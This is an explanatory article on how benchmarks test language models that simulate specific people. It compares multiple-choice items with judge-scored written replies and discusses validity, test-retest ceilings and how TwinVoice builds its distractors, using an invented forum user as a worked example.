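# Evaluating how well language models simulate specific people: multiple-choice tests and judged free responses

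## The task and the two ways of testing it

Persona simulation is the use of a language model to respond as one particular person would. The model works from material by or about that person, such as old forum posts, survey answers or interview transcripts. Depending on the field, researchers call the result a digital twin or a user simulator. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which concerns survey respondents, defines a twin as one built from a real person's answers that should respond to new questions as that person would. Social scientists hope to use twins in place of some of their respondents. Software developers want simulated users for testing chat assistants, and others want personal assistants that can write on their owner's behalf. All of these uses require the model's responses to match the real person's, at least roughly. Researchers usually test this with a benchmark, a fixed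 set of test cases with a rule for scoring them.

*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that uses both of the procedures compared here, defines the task in notation that also fits most other benchmarks. The target person has a history H = {h₁, …, hₙ} of earlier posts, answers or conversations. The person's actual response to a new situation s, such as a post to answer or a survey question, is the reference response, r\*. The model M receives H and s, but is never shown r\* labelled as the reference response.

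In a discriminative protocol, the model chooses from a shuffled set of candidates, C = {r\*, r₁, r₂, r₃}, where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are wrong options called distractors. In a generative protocol, the model writes its own reply r without being given any options. Requiring r to match r\* word for word would be too strict, so benchmarks often compare the two using a judge, a language model that scores or compares responses written by another model.

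The history H must not contain the answer r\*, because the model could copy it. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) had models predict people's comments on X and on a news site. They supplied between 3 and 29 earlier pairs of post and reply and asked for the next reply. In some runs they added a short biography that another model had inferred from the same person's comments. They kept the reply under test out of the biography too, because a summary can also leak the answer.

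### One person, a character, a group

Role-playing models existed before anyone tried to simulate private individuals, and people can easily mistake success at the older tasks for success at the newer one. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides personas into demographic ones (a mathematician, a voter of a certain age), well-established characters (real or fictional), and individualized ones built from a single user's data.

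A model that plays a famous character such as Hermione Granger has very probably been trained on the novels and on a good deal of writing about them. For a private individual, it has only H and whatever it can infer from H. A new line for Hermione is good if readers find it in character, since there is no fact about what she said outside the books. A line for a real person can be compared with what that person actually said, which may have been out of character. A model can therefore play Hermione very well and still fail to simulate an ordinary forum user. It can also be good at drawing inferences from thirty forum posts but play Hermione badly because it doesn't know the plot of the novels.

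Invented profiles raise a similar problem. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places a trait such as veganism inside a long synthetic profile and checks whether the model keeps meat out of the cart when it orders dinner through a mock restaurant site. This tests whether a model acts on what its profile contains. A simulator of real people needs that ability, but here the correct action follows from the profile by design, and there is no real person's order to compare with the model's.

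Results from simulating groups are easily mistaken for evidence about specific people. According to *Mind the Gaps* (2026), the earliest simulators modeled populations. Argyle and colleagues gave a model the social and demographic backgrounds of real respondents, reproduced the spread of opinion in many subgroups, and called the output "silicon samples". They compared distributions but did not assess whether each simulated respondent matched the corresponding human.

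A model that better matches a group's distribution of answers can be worse at predicting each person's answer. Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question and 60 say yes. One model assigns 60 yeses and 40 noes at random. It reproduces the distribution exactly, but because it uses no information about any individual, it predicts an average of only 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52 answers correctly. Another model correctly predicts all 40 noes and 50 of the 60 yeses. It gets 90 answers right, but its predictions are split evenly, so its share of yeses is ten points too low. A pollster would prefer the first model, but someone who wants to know what a particular person thinks needs the second.

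Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, argue that accuracy about groups and accuracy about individuals can diverge. Randomly reassigning a set of synthetic answers across people leaves every group total unchanged but removes all information about individuals. Conversely, predictions can all be too high and still rank people correctly. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) describes a practical case in which a model had been assigning too many of the people it simulated to one type and too few to another. Giving it fuller profiles of those people reduced both errors, which moved the predicted distribution closer to the truth, but the model was right about fewer individuals. A twin should therefore be trusted only at the level of inference at which someone has checked it against human data, as Zhang and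 Ma (2026) also conclude in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*.

### One case, tested both ways

Take an invented person, Dorte, who posts in the online forum of a mid-sized town. Her history H holds three posts:

- On a plan to close the library on Mondays: "Fine. Then open it Sundays, when people with jobs can go."
- On a photograph of a new cycle lane: "Lovely paint. Where does the snow go?"
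- On a complaint about late buses: "The 14 was late nine times in March. I wrote them down."

The new situation s is a post by a neighbour: "The council wants to shut the ticket office at the station and leave us with the two machines. Good riddance or big mistake?" Dorte's actual answer, the reference response r\*, was: "Both machines were out of order on Tuesday. Ask me again when they've worked for a month."

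For the discriminative protocol, the benchmark's designers collect three answers that other forum members gave to the same post and shuffle them with Dorte's:

- A. "Big mistake. My mother is 84 and she is not going to learn a touchscreen now."
- B. "About time. Who still buys a ticket from a human being?"
- C. "Both machines were out of order on Tuesday. Ask me again when they've worked for a month."
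- D. "Typical of this council. They'll cut anything except their own expenses."

The model reads the three old posts, the neighbour's post and the four candidates, with an instruction to answer as Dorte and name the reply she would most likely give. Nothing in H mentions the station. But Dorte keeps records of things that fail, and she tends to raise a practical difficulty where others take sides, and both habits point to C. Suppose the model picks C. It scores 1 for this item; any other letter would have scored 0. Over N items, each with its own person, the benchmark reports accuracy, the share of correct picks:

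Accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[M(Hᵢ, sᵢ, Cᵢ) = rᵢ\*]

The bracket equals 1 when the choice is right and 0 when it is wrong. A model that guesses at random among four options averages 25 per cent.

In the generative protocol, the model receives the same three posts and the same question but no answer options, and is told to write only Dorte's reply. Suppose it writes, "Machines are fine until one eats your card. Who do you complain to then, the other machine?"

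The judge now receives the neighbour's post, Dorte's real answer, the model's answer and a scoring guide. Under the guide by Du and colleagues, the judge gives the reply a score from 1 to 5 based on its opinion, its reasoning and facts, and its style. A 5 means that the reply could replace the original on all three criteria, and a 4 means that it has only small differences in style. A 3 means that it keeps the core opinion but loses noticeable detail in its reasoning or style. A 2 means that it fails badly on at least one criterion, and a 1 means that it is irrelevant or contradicts the original.

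A judge following the guide would probably give the model's reply a 3. Both replies express distrust of the machines, and both are two short, dry sentences. But the model's reply loses detail. Dorte argued from a breakdown on Tuesday and offered to change her mind, whereas the model argued from an imagined mishap and made no such offer. No model could have done much better on the facts, since the breakdown isn't mentioned in the history or the question.

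### Validity and reliability

The two numbers in this case, a 1 and a 3, have no meaning until someone says what they are supposed to show. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon, and designers then base a claim on them. Here the task might be choosing among four replies, the metric the share of correct choices, and the phenomenon something like "knowing how Dorte responds". The links between these can be weak, and designers do not always examine them. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks reviewed in the paper, only 53.4 per cent came with any evidence that the score reflected the phenomenon.

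Validity is the strength of those links, or how well a score supports the claim that someone draws from it. The standard reference, *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American associations (AERA, APA and NCME), ties validity to a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use and rejects calling a test valid in general. Dorte's item shows why. The model's choice of C is decent, if small, evidence that it can tell her reply from three others, but poor evidence that it could have written her reply. The second half of the example suggests that it could not.

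A score is reliable if repeating the measurement would give the same result. The repetition can vary in several ways. The designers could shuffle the options again and see whether the model still picks Dorte's reply. They could run the same judge twice on the same text, or use a different judge. A stricter judge might treat an imagined mishap as an entirely different line of reasoning from a recorded breakdown, and give a 2. The designers could also test the model on another of Dorte's replies, which might be easier.

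*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains, in its summary of the psychometric literature, that a measurement can be reliable without being valid, though high validity requires high reliability. For example, a judge that gives a 4 to every reply shorter than twenty words would produce perfectly repeatable scores, but they would measure brevity. Adding test cases would not help, because averaging over many items reduces random fluctuation, such as a judge wavering between 2 and 3, but does not remove a constant bias.

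### Four claims

A reader who sees a high score on a persona benchmark might take it to support any of four claims:

1. The model can recognise the person's reply. Given four replies to the neighbour's post, it finds Dorte's.
2. The model can predict the person's choices. Given the survey question "Should the ticket office stay open?" with the answers yes, no and don't know, it ticks the box that Dorte ticks.
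3. The model can write what the person would say. Its reply makes Dorte's point on Dorte's grounds.
4. The model can sound like the person. Someone who has read Dorte's posts would take the reply for one of hers.

Recognising a person's reply is a different task from predicting their choice, though both involve options. Forum replies carry their writers' voices, so a model can identify Dorte's by its style even if it cannot predict her position on ticket offices. A "yes" or "no" offers no such clue, because it reads the same whoever ticks it. Huang and colleagues point out that a model can also write eloquently in the voice of a vegan and still choose meat, so imitating a person's voice well does not guarantee making the choices they would make.

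A response can just as easily match Dorte's style without matching her view, or the reverse. "Queue of eleven at the desk on Friday. I counted. Bring on the machines." sounds very like Dorte but takes a side she did not take. "I have concerns about the reliability of the machines and would suggest a trial period" is close to her actual view, but she would never post it in those words. Schwager and colleagues warn of an even weaker resemblance, where text looks like a social media comment but not like one from any particular user.

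The phrase "would say" is ambiguous. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* that the same person in the same context could say many different things. Dorte, for example, might well have asked who would fix the machines in winter. On a strict reading, the claim about writing is that the model reproduces what she did say, which a judge tests by comparing r with r\*. On a looser reading, the model only has to produce something she could have said. Wang, Zhang and colleagues test this with an indistinguishability test, in which a judge sees the person's history and two replies, one real and one generated, and rates which one the person wrote. Their judge considers the person's motive and the fit with the conversation as well as tone.

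Voice can also be measured separately. In *EVAL4SIM*, Bao, Perez and colleagues (2026) give separate scores for whether a simulated speaker keeps a recognisable style, whether the speaker's traits come through in the conversation, and whether the talk flows naturally. They also mark a simulation down for exceeding the human level. For example, a simulated Dorte who counted something in every post would be easy to identify but not much like her.

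Researchers use both protocols because each has strengths the other lacks. Scoring multiple-choice answers takes no judgement. The model either picked the correct option or did not, so two laboratories that mark the same answers will get the same total. Written replies take more work to score, and the judge can make mistakes, but they are closer to actual use, since anyone who deploys a stand-in for Dorte will give it a post and expect a written reply. Du and colleagues justify using both as a balance between objectivity and ecological validity, which is how closely a test resembles the setting it is meant to represent. Educational testers have long faced the same tradeoff. AERA, APA and NCME note that tests relying on ratings of extended answers tend to be less reliable than multiple-choice tests but can sometimes more directly measure what testers are interested in.

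## The reference answer and how consistent people are with themselves

Dorte answered her neighbour's post once. If she had read it a week later, with both machines working again, she might have written something else, and both protocols would have scored the model against that instead. The significance of a score against her one recorded answer therefore depends on how different a second answer would have been.

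### Where references come from

Surveys supply the tidiest reference answers because everyone gets the same questions and options. Researchers hide some of each person's answers and have the model predict them. *Synthetic Personalities* takes its answers from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has questioned the same households over many years, and holds back 183 questions for 500 people. The paper uses this panel, which wasn't designed for testing language models, because companies hold similarly untidy records on their own customers.

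Most written references come from texts that people wrote for their own purposes. The benchmark in *HUMANLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) contains 216,000 responses by 26,000 users. They come from YouTube comments on news videos, Amazon book reviews, Reddit threads about personal problems, responses to political blog posts on Medium, chats with AI assistants, and emails from the energy company Enron. The amount of text per person varies widely. The 209 book reviewers wrote an average of 192 reviews each, while the 10,900 YouTube users wrote 43,000 comments, about four each. The chat logs lack precise user identifiers, so Wu and colleagues built no profiles for them, and the model is given only the conversation so far.

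Interviews can enter as history instead, when the model reads a transcript and predicts the person's answers to a separate questionnaire.

The source of a reference answer affects how stable it is likely to be. People write YouTube comments because they care enough to do so, but a survey respondent has to choose an answer even to a question she has never thought about, and she may well choose a different one if asked again.

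### Keeping the answer away from the model

The history should end before the test situation begins. A later post can reveal the answer ("As I said, both machines were broken"), and a simulator in real use would not have that post. Wu and colleagues therefore sort most of their material by date and test on the most recent posts, videos and articles. They write each user's profile from at most 20 of that user's earliest responses.

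Taking the history from before the test does not help when both cover the same thing. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, then gave them the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on attitudes and background. Some survey questions nearly repeated interview questions, such as whether the respondent's mother had worked for pay. The researchers screened all 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions and dropped 27 of the 177 survey questions from the test. The interview-based simulations scored 72.4 per cent with those questions included and 69.4 per cent without them.

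Even on the remaining 150 questions, the person states their answer in the transcript about a tenth of the time, and states or implies it about four times in ten. For example, someone who mentions 17 years on disability benefits implies that she has no supervisor at work. Inferring this is a legitimate part of simulating her, but it is closer to reading comprehension than to predicting an attitude. For political attitudes and votes, people state or imply only about a quarter of their answers in the transcripts.

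The reference answer may also be in the model's training data, and this risk is greatest for public figures. A senator's remarks on a bill appear in the official record, in newspapers and in years of commentary. A model that produces her position may have memorized it, and the benchmark will count that as simulation. Removing her name helps little if the wording of the speech or the details of the bill identify her. Ordinary people's words have fewer copies online, but they can also be in the training data. The Enron emails were public for many years before today's models were trained, so splitting them into earlier and later emails does not ensure that the later ones are new to the model.

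Researchers can avoid this by using unpublished answers, or answers given after the model's training cutoff. Park and colleagues have not released their interview transcripts, and they share the survey answers only through an access procedure.

### Asking people twice

If people change their own answers, even a very good model will miss some of them. Researchers estimate how many by putting the same questions to the same people again. A person's test-retest consistency is the share of questions on which the two answers agree. For person i and Q questions, with first answers a and second answers a′:

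Consistencyᵢ = (1/Q) Σ 1[aᵢq = a′ᵢq]

Normalised accuracy divides the model's accuracy for that person by this figure:

Normalised accuracyᵢ = Accuracyᵢ / Consistencyᵢ

If someone repeats 80 of 100 answers and the model predicts 68 of the original ones, normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 0.85. Readers can easily mistake this for 85 correct answers out of 100. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) warns against misreading the widely quoted 85 per cent from the first version of Park and colleagues' study in this way.

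Their participants retook everything except the interview about two weeks later, and gave the same answer to 79.5 per cent of the 150 GSS questions. The current version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. Its normalised accuracy is 0.88 with the interviews, 0.92 with both interviews and survey answers, and 0.77 with only five demographic facts. The older GPT-4o scores 0.83, 0.86 and 0.71. (*Synthetic Personalities* quotes 0.74 for demographics, from an earlier version of the paper.) GPT-4o's 0.83 corresponds to getting 65.6 per cent of the answers right.

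*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans in four waves in early 2025, with 500 questions across the first three. The fourth wave repeated 88 questions, mostly from classic experiments on judgement and from a study of what people would buy at various prices. It opened two weeks after the third wave and four weeks after the first, so the retest interval depends on the question. Given each person's other answers, GPT-4.1-mini, a small 2025 model, reached 71.7 per cent accuracy. The people themselves reached 81.7 per cent on the retest, so the model's accuracy was about 0.88 of theirs.

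Park and colleagues report the same ratio for interviews, but the two studies score answers differently. Park and colleagues require an exact match on the GSS. Toubia and colleagues give partial credit on numerical scales by subtracting the error, as a share of the scale's range, from 1. If a person picks 5 on a five-point scale and the model picks 4, the model scores 0.75 under their rule and 0 under the exact-match rule.

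Partial credit also raises the score a model can get without any information about the person. Random guessing gets 59.2 per cent on the questions used by Toubia and colleagues, which would be a normalised accuracy of about 0.72. On the GSS, random guessing gets only 35 per cent, but giving everyone the sample's most common answer gets 59.3 per cent, or about 0.75 after normalising. The floor for a ratio of 0.88 is therefore well above zero. The last column below shows how much of the gap between that floor and people's own consistency each simulation closes.

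| Simulation | Floor | Model | People's retest | Normalised accuracy | Share of the distance from floor to retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, demographics | 59.3% | 60.4% | 79.5% | 0.77 | 5% |
| Park and colleagues, interviews | 59.3% | 69.4% | 79.5% | 0.88 | 50% |
| Park and colleagues, interviews and surveys | 59.3% | 72.8% | 79.5% | 0.92 | 67% |
| Toubia and colleagues, survey answers | 59.2% | 71.7% | 81.7% | 0.88 | 56% |

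The demographic simulation scores 0.77, which is barely better than giving everyone the same answer. The floor in the bottom row is random guessing, so the 56 per cent there probably overstates how good the result is. *Synthetic Personalities* summarises a later study on the same panel, in which simulations based on full survey histories did hardly better than those based on demographics alone.

The retest interval also affects the ratio. People change their minds more over two years than over two weeks, which lowers their consistency and raises the ratio even if the model is no better. Park and colleagues compared their participants' two-week consistency with published reliability estimates from GSS panels whose waves were two years apart. The two-week consistency was higher on 108 of 131 shared questions, so a two-week retest appears to set a fairly demanding standard.

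A simulation may also have an advantage when its history and the reference answers come from the same sitting. Park and colleagues also scored their simulations against the second-wave answers. Accuracy fell from 69.3 to 67.7 per cent with survey answers as history, and from 72.8 to 70.7 with surveys and interviews together, but hardly changed with demographics alone (60.4 to 60.3). It is more likely that the model picks up something of how a person was answering that day than that people answered more carelessly the second time, which should have lowered accuracy with demographics too. A person retaking the survey two weeks later doesn't have this advantage in matching her earlier answers.

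Averaging can also distort the ratio. Park and colleagues divide each person's accuracy by that person's consistency and then average the ratios, so people with very low consistency can raise the average. For the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits, they use correlations instead of exact matches. The combined simulation's average correlation with participants is 0.86, and the participants' own retest correlation is 0.95. Dividing the first average by the second gives about 0.91, but the paper's normalised figure is 1.00. The main text of the current version reports raw accuracy next to retest consistency and leaves the ratio to the supplement, which seems better.

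### How a model can score above 1

Park and colleagues describe a normalised accuracy of 1.0 as predicting a person's answers as accurately as the person repeats them, but higher scores are possible.

Suppose a question has two options, and each time someone asks, a certain person answers A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, regardless of what she said before. Her two answers agree if both are A or both are B:

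0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

A model that has learned her behaviour perfectly also answers A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent of the time. It matches her reference answer with the same probability as she does, 0.68, so its normalised accuracy is exactly 1. A cruder model that always answers A matches her reference answer 80 per cent of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.80 / 0.68, or about 1.18, which is higher than the perfect model's.

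The same holds for any uneven split. If the person gives her commoner answer with probability p, the model that always gives it has a normalised accuracy of

p / (p² + (1 − p)²)

This is above 1 when p is strictly between one half and 1, and peaks at about 1.21 when p is about 0.71. It equals 1 only if the person picks between the two answers at random with equal probability or always gives the same answer. With more than two options, always giving the person's most common answer still scores at least as well as sampling answers at the rates the person gives them.

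Real people fit this model imperfectly. Some remember what they ticked two weeks ago and repeat it, which raises their consistency, while others change their minds, which lowers it. Still, the calculation gives a rough idea of how far above the retest figure a model could score. On the 52 GSS questions with two options, participants gave the same answer both times in 88.4 per cent of cases. If all the inconsistency came from questions that people answered at random, no model could be expected to beat 88.4 per cent. If instead everyone chose their preferred answer with the same probability p on every question, solving p² + (1 − p)² = 0.884 gives p ≈ 0.938, and a model that always predicted the preferred answer would be expected to score 93.8 per cent. The best possible score under these assumptions lies between the two figures. The combined simulation of Park and colleagues scored 83.8 per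 cent, so it was between about 5 and 10 points short.

A model therefore scores higher on accuracy if it predicts a person's most common answer than if it reproduces her variation. Current simulations already behave much more like the first kind of model. When Park and colleagues ran the interview simulation twice for 200 participants, it gave the same GSS answer 96 per cent of the time, while the participants did so 80 per cent of the time. On individual Big Five questions the gap was wider, at 92 per cent against 58. Toubia and colleagues varied temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, and found a small difference in the expected direction. Accuracy was 71.7 per cent at temperature 0 and 71.2 per cent at 0.7, though a half-point gap is weak evidence by itself.

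A model that always gives the same answer is fine for getting the best single guess at how Dorte will vote on the ticket office. It is a poor stand-in for her in a study of how often people change their answers, or in a simulation that asks her similar questions many times. A researcher who cares about this variation can ask the model for probabilities instead of a single choice. Park and colleagues did this for 200 participants and used the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and what happened. On average, the score is best when the model gives the true probabilities, so for the person above, "80 per cent A" would score better than "certainly A".

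### The ceiling for free text

Written replies have no such simple measure of agreement. Exact matching would put almost everyone's consistency at zero, because one person might express the same disagreement as "not a good start" or "bad idea" (an example from Wu and colleagues). A judge can ignore differences in wording, but the person may also argue differently the second time or notice a different part of the post.

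Suppose the neighbour asks Dorte again two weeks later and she writes, "The left one has behaved since Monday. The right one still won't take coins." She is still waiting to see whether the machines work, but her evidence is new and she no longer offers to change her mind. A judge comparing this with her original reply under the five-point guide from the previous section might well give it a 3, the same score as the model's reply about the machine that eats cards. The model would then have matched Dorte's original reply as well as she did herself. If she had instead repeated her original point almost word for word and earned a 5, the model's 3 would look mediocre. We need her second reply to tell how good the model's score is.

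Published scores for written replies have this problem. Wu and colleagues had a judge rate how well generated replies matched the real ones in stance, emotion, manner of arguing and similar qualities. Their trained simulator averaged 13.2 out of 100 across the six kinds of text, and Qwen3-8B, the model they started from, averaged 9.5. They conclude that simulating real users' responses is still extremely hard. That is probably true of these models, which are small by the standards of 2026, but the scores may be low partly because the same person could have replied differently.

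Another part of their study gives some reason to think so. In it, 111 people answered a Reddit post and then compared their own reply with simulated ones. Of the participants, 55.9 per cent called the trained simulator's reply "mostly similar" or "nearly identical" to theirs. The judge had given the same simulator 25.6 out of 100 on the benchmark's Reddit portion. The two numbers can't be compared directly because the people, posts and scales all differ, but a low score from a judge evidently doesn't always mean that the person would find the reply far from their own.

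The two studies that report retest figures for closed questions report none for open ones. Toubia and colleagues asked people to describe themselves and to list their thoughts during economic games, but only once each, and the repeated questions all had yes-or-no or numerical answers. Park and colleagues repeated everything except the interview. Social media posts and old emails provide no retest data either, because people don't encounter exactly the same thread twice.

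Researchers could in principle measure the ceiling by asking the same people the same open questions two weeks apart and having the judge score each second reply against the first, under the rules it applies to the model. They would then divide the model's score by the average of these scores, as survey studies do with test-retest consistency. Some people would remember their first reply and paraphrase it, and this risk is greater for a paragraph that took effort to write than for one multiple-choice answer among 150.

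Even then, a model could score above 1, for much the same reason as in the two-option case. Suppose Dorte is equally likely to object that the machines break down or that they freeze in winter, and gives one objection each time. A second reply earns a 5 if it raises the same objection as the first and a 2 if it raises the other, so her average against herself is 3.5. A model that always mentions both objections might get a 4 every time, since it includes her actual point along with one she didn't make. It would then score higher than she does against herself, even though she would never give both objections in one reply.

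Wang and colleagues saw something like this with GPT-5. Its replies to Reddit threads scored high on similarity to the real comments, even though the judge was supposed to mark down extra content. They suggest this was probably because the replies were so long that they happened to cover more of the points people had made. Their length hurt GPT-5 in the indistinguishability test, where the judge could do no better than chance at telling a perfect simulator's replies from real ones.

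## Multiple-choice tests: how they are built and what they measure

A multiple-choice test avoids the problem of paraphrase, but how hard it is to find Dorte's reply depends largely on the wrong options the designers use. TwinVoice is a useful example because it does not produce its wrong options the same way in all three of its parts.

### How TwinVoice builds its items

TwinVoice has 5,687 items from three sources, which Du and colleagues call social, interpersonal and narrative personas. The social items come from Chinese microblog posts and replies in PChatbot, an existing dataset. The interpersonal items come from Telegram messages in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Russian. The narrative items come from English novels, so the people being simulated are fictional characters.

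Before building items, the designers filtered out replies like "lol" and "congratulations", which anyone could have written. For the microblogs, they required an average reply length above 10 and removed the fifth with the lowest type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number of words), which is low for people who repeat themselves. For Telegram, they dropped near-duplicates and messages of fewer than five tokens (words or pieces of words), then kept the top tenth by TF-IDF, a score that is high for text full of words that are rare elsewhere in the collection.

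The finished items have the same format as Dorte's, with the real reply shuffled among three distractors. Random guessing on 5,687 items would score between 23.9 and 26.1 per cent about 95 times in 100. The published average is the unweighted mean of the accuracies on the three sources, so fictional characters account for a third of it.

### A filter that favours the right answer

The microblog items also pass through a filter based on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, and texts with similar topics or wording get similar lists. The filter keeps items in which the true reply's embedding is more similar to that of the user's history than the distractors' embeddings are.

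An embedding comparison can easily identify a user's real reply when it closely resembles something they wrote before. In one published example, a user had written of a television series, "I watched this show for Huang Zitao, I think his acting is great." Their real reply to a post about another series was that they watched it for Liu Tao, whose acting keeps getting better. The two sentences are nearly the same apart from the actor. In another example, the user had noticed that a roof had no snow and concluded that the house was well heated. In the real reply, to a post about cars drifting on ice, the user reasoned from a narrow river channel and a nearby road that a vehicle probably hadn't fallen in while drifting. The two texts share a habit of reasoning but hardly any words, so an embedding comparison has much less similarity to detect.

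Filtering removes some replies that reveal nothing about their writer and would only add noise to the test. It also removes some replies whose writer could be identified, but not by matching words and topics alone, because the filter can't distinguish the two kinds.

Keeping only the items where an embedding comparison favours the true reply probably raises the score. Suppose 400 of 1,000 candidate items pass this filter, and a model gets 70 per cent of those right and 40 per cent of the other 600. Its accuracy on the whole set is (280 + 240) / 1,000, or 52 per cent, but its reported score is 70 per cent because the benchmark keeps only the 400. The reported score will be too high whenever a model does better on the kept items than on the rest. A language model very likely does, since it can detect similar topics and wording, as the embedding comparison does.

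The filter also ensures that a trivial program that picks whichever candidate is closest to the history would do very well on the remaining items, so beating 25 per cent on them is not much of an achievement. It would also tend to drop replies that are out of character, such as one enthusiastic post about a new tram if Dorte wrote it after years of complaints. Accuracy on the filtered items is therefore better evidence of how well a model predicts a person's typical replies than of how well it predicts their replies in general.

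### What the best choice is

When the other options come from other people, picking the reply that Dorte is most likely to write is not the best strategy for a model.

Write the shuffled candidates as c₁, c₂, c₃ and c₄. Let p(c) be the probability that Dorte would write c in answer to this post, and q(c) the probability that a random other member of the forum would. If Dorte wrote c₁ and three random members wrote the rest, the probability of getting exactly these four replies is

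p(c₁) × q(c₂) × q(c₃) × q(c₄)

If she wrote c₂ instead, it is

q(c₁) × p(c₂) × q(c₃) × q(c₄)

and so on. Shuffling makes every position equally likely beforehand, so these four products can be compared directly. Dividing each of them by q(c₁) × q(c₂) × q(c₃) × q(c₄) doesn't change their order, and it leaves p(c₁)/q(c₁) for the first, p(c₂)/q(c₂) for the second, and likewise for the others. The probability that Dorte wrote candidate k is then

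P(Dorte wrote cₖ) = [p(cₖ)/q(cₖ)] / Σⱼ [p(cⱼ)/q(cⱼ)]

The best choice is the candidate with the highest likelihood ratio, p/q. This is the reply most characteristic of Dorte compared with everyone else.

In an example with only two candidates, reply A is "Has anyone kept a log of the breakdowns?" and reply B is "Big mistake." Dorte would write A with probability 0.02, and a random forum member would write it with probability 0.001. For B, the probabilities are 0.05 for Dorte and 0.04 for a random member.

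| | From Dorte (p) | From people in general (q) | Ratio | Probability that Dorte wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 | 94% |
| Reply B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.25 | 6% |

Dorte is two and a half times as likely to write B as A, but someone else could easily have written B and almost certainly didn't write A. A model that picks what Dorte is most likely to say chooses B and is wrong 16 times out of 17.

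In many items the same reply is the best choice on both counts. Still, a high score shows only that the model can find what separates Dorte from the others, which is narrower than knowing what she would say. To do this, the model also needs a good idea of what the others would say. An assistant that used this rule to answer posts on her behalf would produce a caricature. It would ask for a log of everything and never just say "Big mistake", although she says that more often.

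The best strategy is different for a survey question, even though it looks like the same kind of test. The options yes, no and don't know are the same for every respondent, and none of them comes from another person's response, so there is no q to divide by. The model should pick the answer that Dorte is most likely to pick.

The ratio also limits how high a score can go. If a reply is about as likely from anyone as from the target person, its ratio is close to 1 and even a perfect model can't identify it. If all four replies amount to "Congratulations!" in half of a benchmark's items, nobody can expect more than 25 per cent on those items, so someone who gets the other half right can expect 62.5 per cent overall.

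Du and colleagues report, as one of TwinVoice's main findings, that advanced models fall short in memory recall and syntactic style. These are two of the benchmark's six abilities, along with opinion consistency, logical reasoning, lexical fidelity (using the person's favourite words) and persona tone. GPT-5 labelled each item with the ability it chiefly requires. It had to choose exactly one label, even when the reply gave no strong sign of any ability, and its instructions suggested memory recall or syntactic style for very generic replies.

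So those two categories probably contain a disproportionate share of the replies that nobody could identify. Models would then score poorly in those categories even if they had no particular trouble with memory or syntax. Human accuracy in each category would help separate the two explanations, because people should also struggle with the generic replies.

### Two prompts for the same task

TwinVoice uses two prompts for choosing a reply. The general prompt instructs the model to act as the user and become their digital twin, and ends with "Which one is most likely something you would say?" The Telegram prompt states that this user wrote one of the four replies and that three other users wrote the rest in answer to the same message. The model must then pick the user's own reply "based on writing style, tone, and expression habits".

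Taken literally, these are different questions. In the example above, the correct answer is B for the general prompt, because Dorte is more likely to say it, and A for the Telegram prompt. The benchmark scores both prompts by whether the model found the real reply, so a model that follows the general prompt as written loses points. A capable model may well ignore the difference, since four lettered replies look like a test with one real answer. But if it doesn't, a difference in accuracy between microblogs and Telegram could come partly from the wording. Running both prompts on the same items would show whether the wording matters.

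The Telegram prompt also tells the model to consider style, while the general prompt mentions both style and mindset. A correct answer on the Telegram test is therefore weaker evidence that the model knows what the person thinks.

Both prompts also call for a reason, but the required format puts the letter before the explanation. Unless a model reasons privately first, it has already chosen by the time it starts to explain. Its explanation may therefore be a justification after the fact, and may not show whether it went by style or by opinion.

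### Where the wrong options come from

Replies by other people to the same post make natural distractors. All four candidates are then on topic and written by humans, so neither topic nor human authorship gives the answer away. If the distractors were replies to other posts, a model given a post about ticket machines could often find the right reply just by checking which one was about ticket machines.

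The difficulty still depends on who wrote the distractors. In the example, a random forum member asks for a log of the breakdowns with probability 0.001. In a forum for retired engineers, this might be 0.01. If nothing else changes, including what the model knows about Dorte, the ratio for reply A falls from 20 to 2, and the probability that she wrote it falls from 94 to 62 per cent. The same model can therefore score quite differently on two benchmarks that take their distractors from different groups of people.

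For the novels, TwinVoice has a language model write the distractors. The model receives the scene, along with the traits, goals and earlier lines of the target character and three other characters. It writes one line for each of the other three. Each line must be possible in the scene, suit its speaker, and match the book's tone and period. The model must also avoid the target's favourite phrases and rewrite any line that sounds like the target.

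This gives the designers a lot of control and lets them produce three distractors for any scene, even one with a single speaker. But the rules also make the items easier by adding clues that real conversation lacks. Characters in the same novel often sound alike because one author wrote them all, but the distractor writer has to remove any such likeness. The instructions also set a preferred length of 8 to 28 words for distractors, so a real line of three or sixty words would stand out.

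A more serious problem with the ratio arises when a model writes the distractors. In that case, q(c) is the probability that this model would produce c, which is tiny for a line by a nineteenth-century novelist. The real line then has a very high ratio whoever the target character is. A model under test could choose correctly by detecting which line a human wrote, without using the character's history.

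Du and colleagues give two incompatible accounts of where the Telegram distractors came from. The prompt describes them as other users' replies to the same message, while another description says GPT-5 generated them. The statement on the use of language models lists distractor options among the things models generated, but the distractors for the novels would be enough to explain that. The project page describes the procedure and shows no items. The published descriptions don't settle the question, but the items could be checked against the public Telegram archive from which the material comes, where any real messages should appear.

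If GPT-5 wrote the distractors, the prompt gives the model false information, and the Telegram score partly measures whether a model can tell human messages from GPT-5's. GPT-5-Chat, one of the models tested, might recognise text like its own more easily than other models do, or might choose it more often because of the resemblance.

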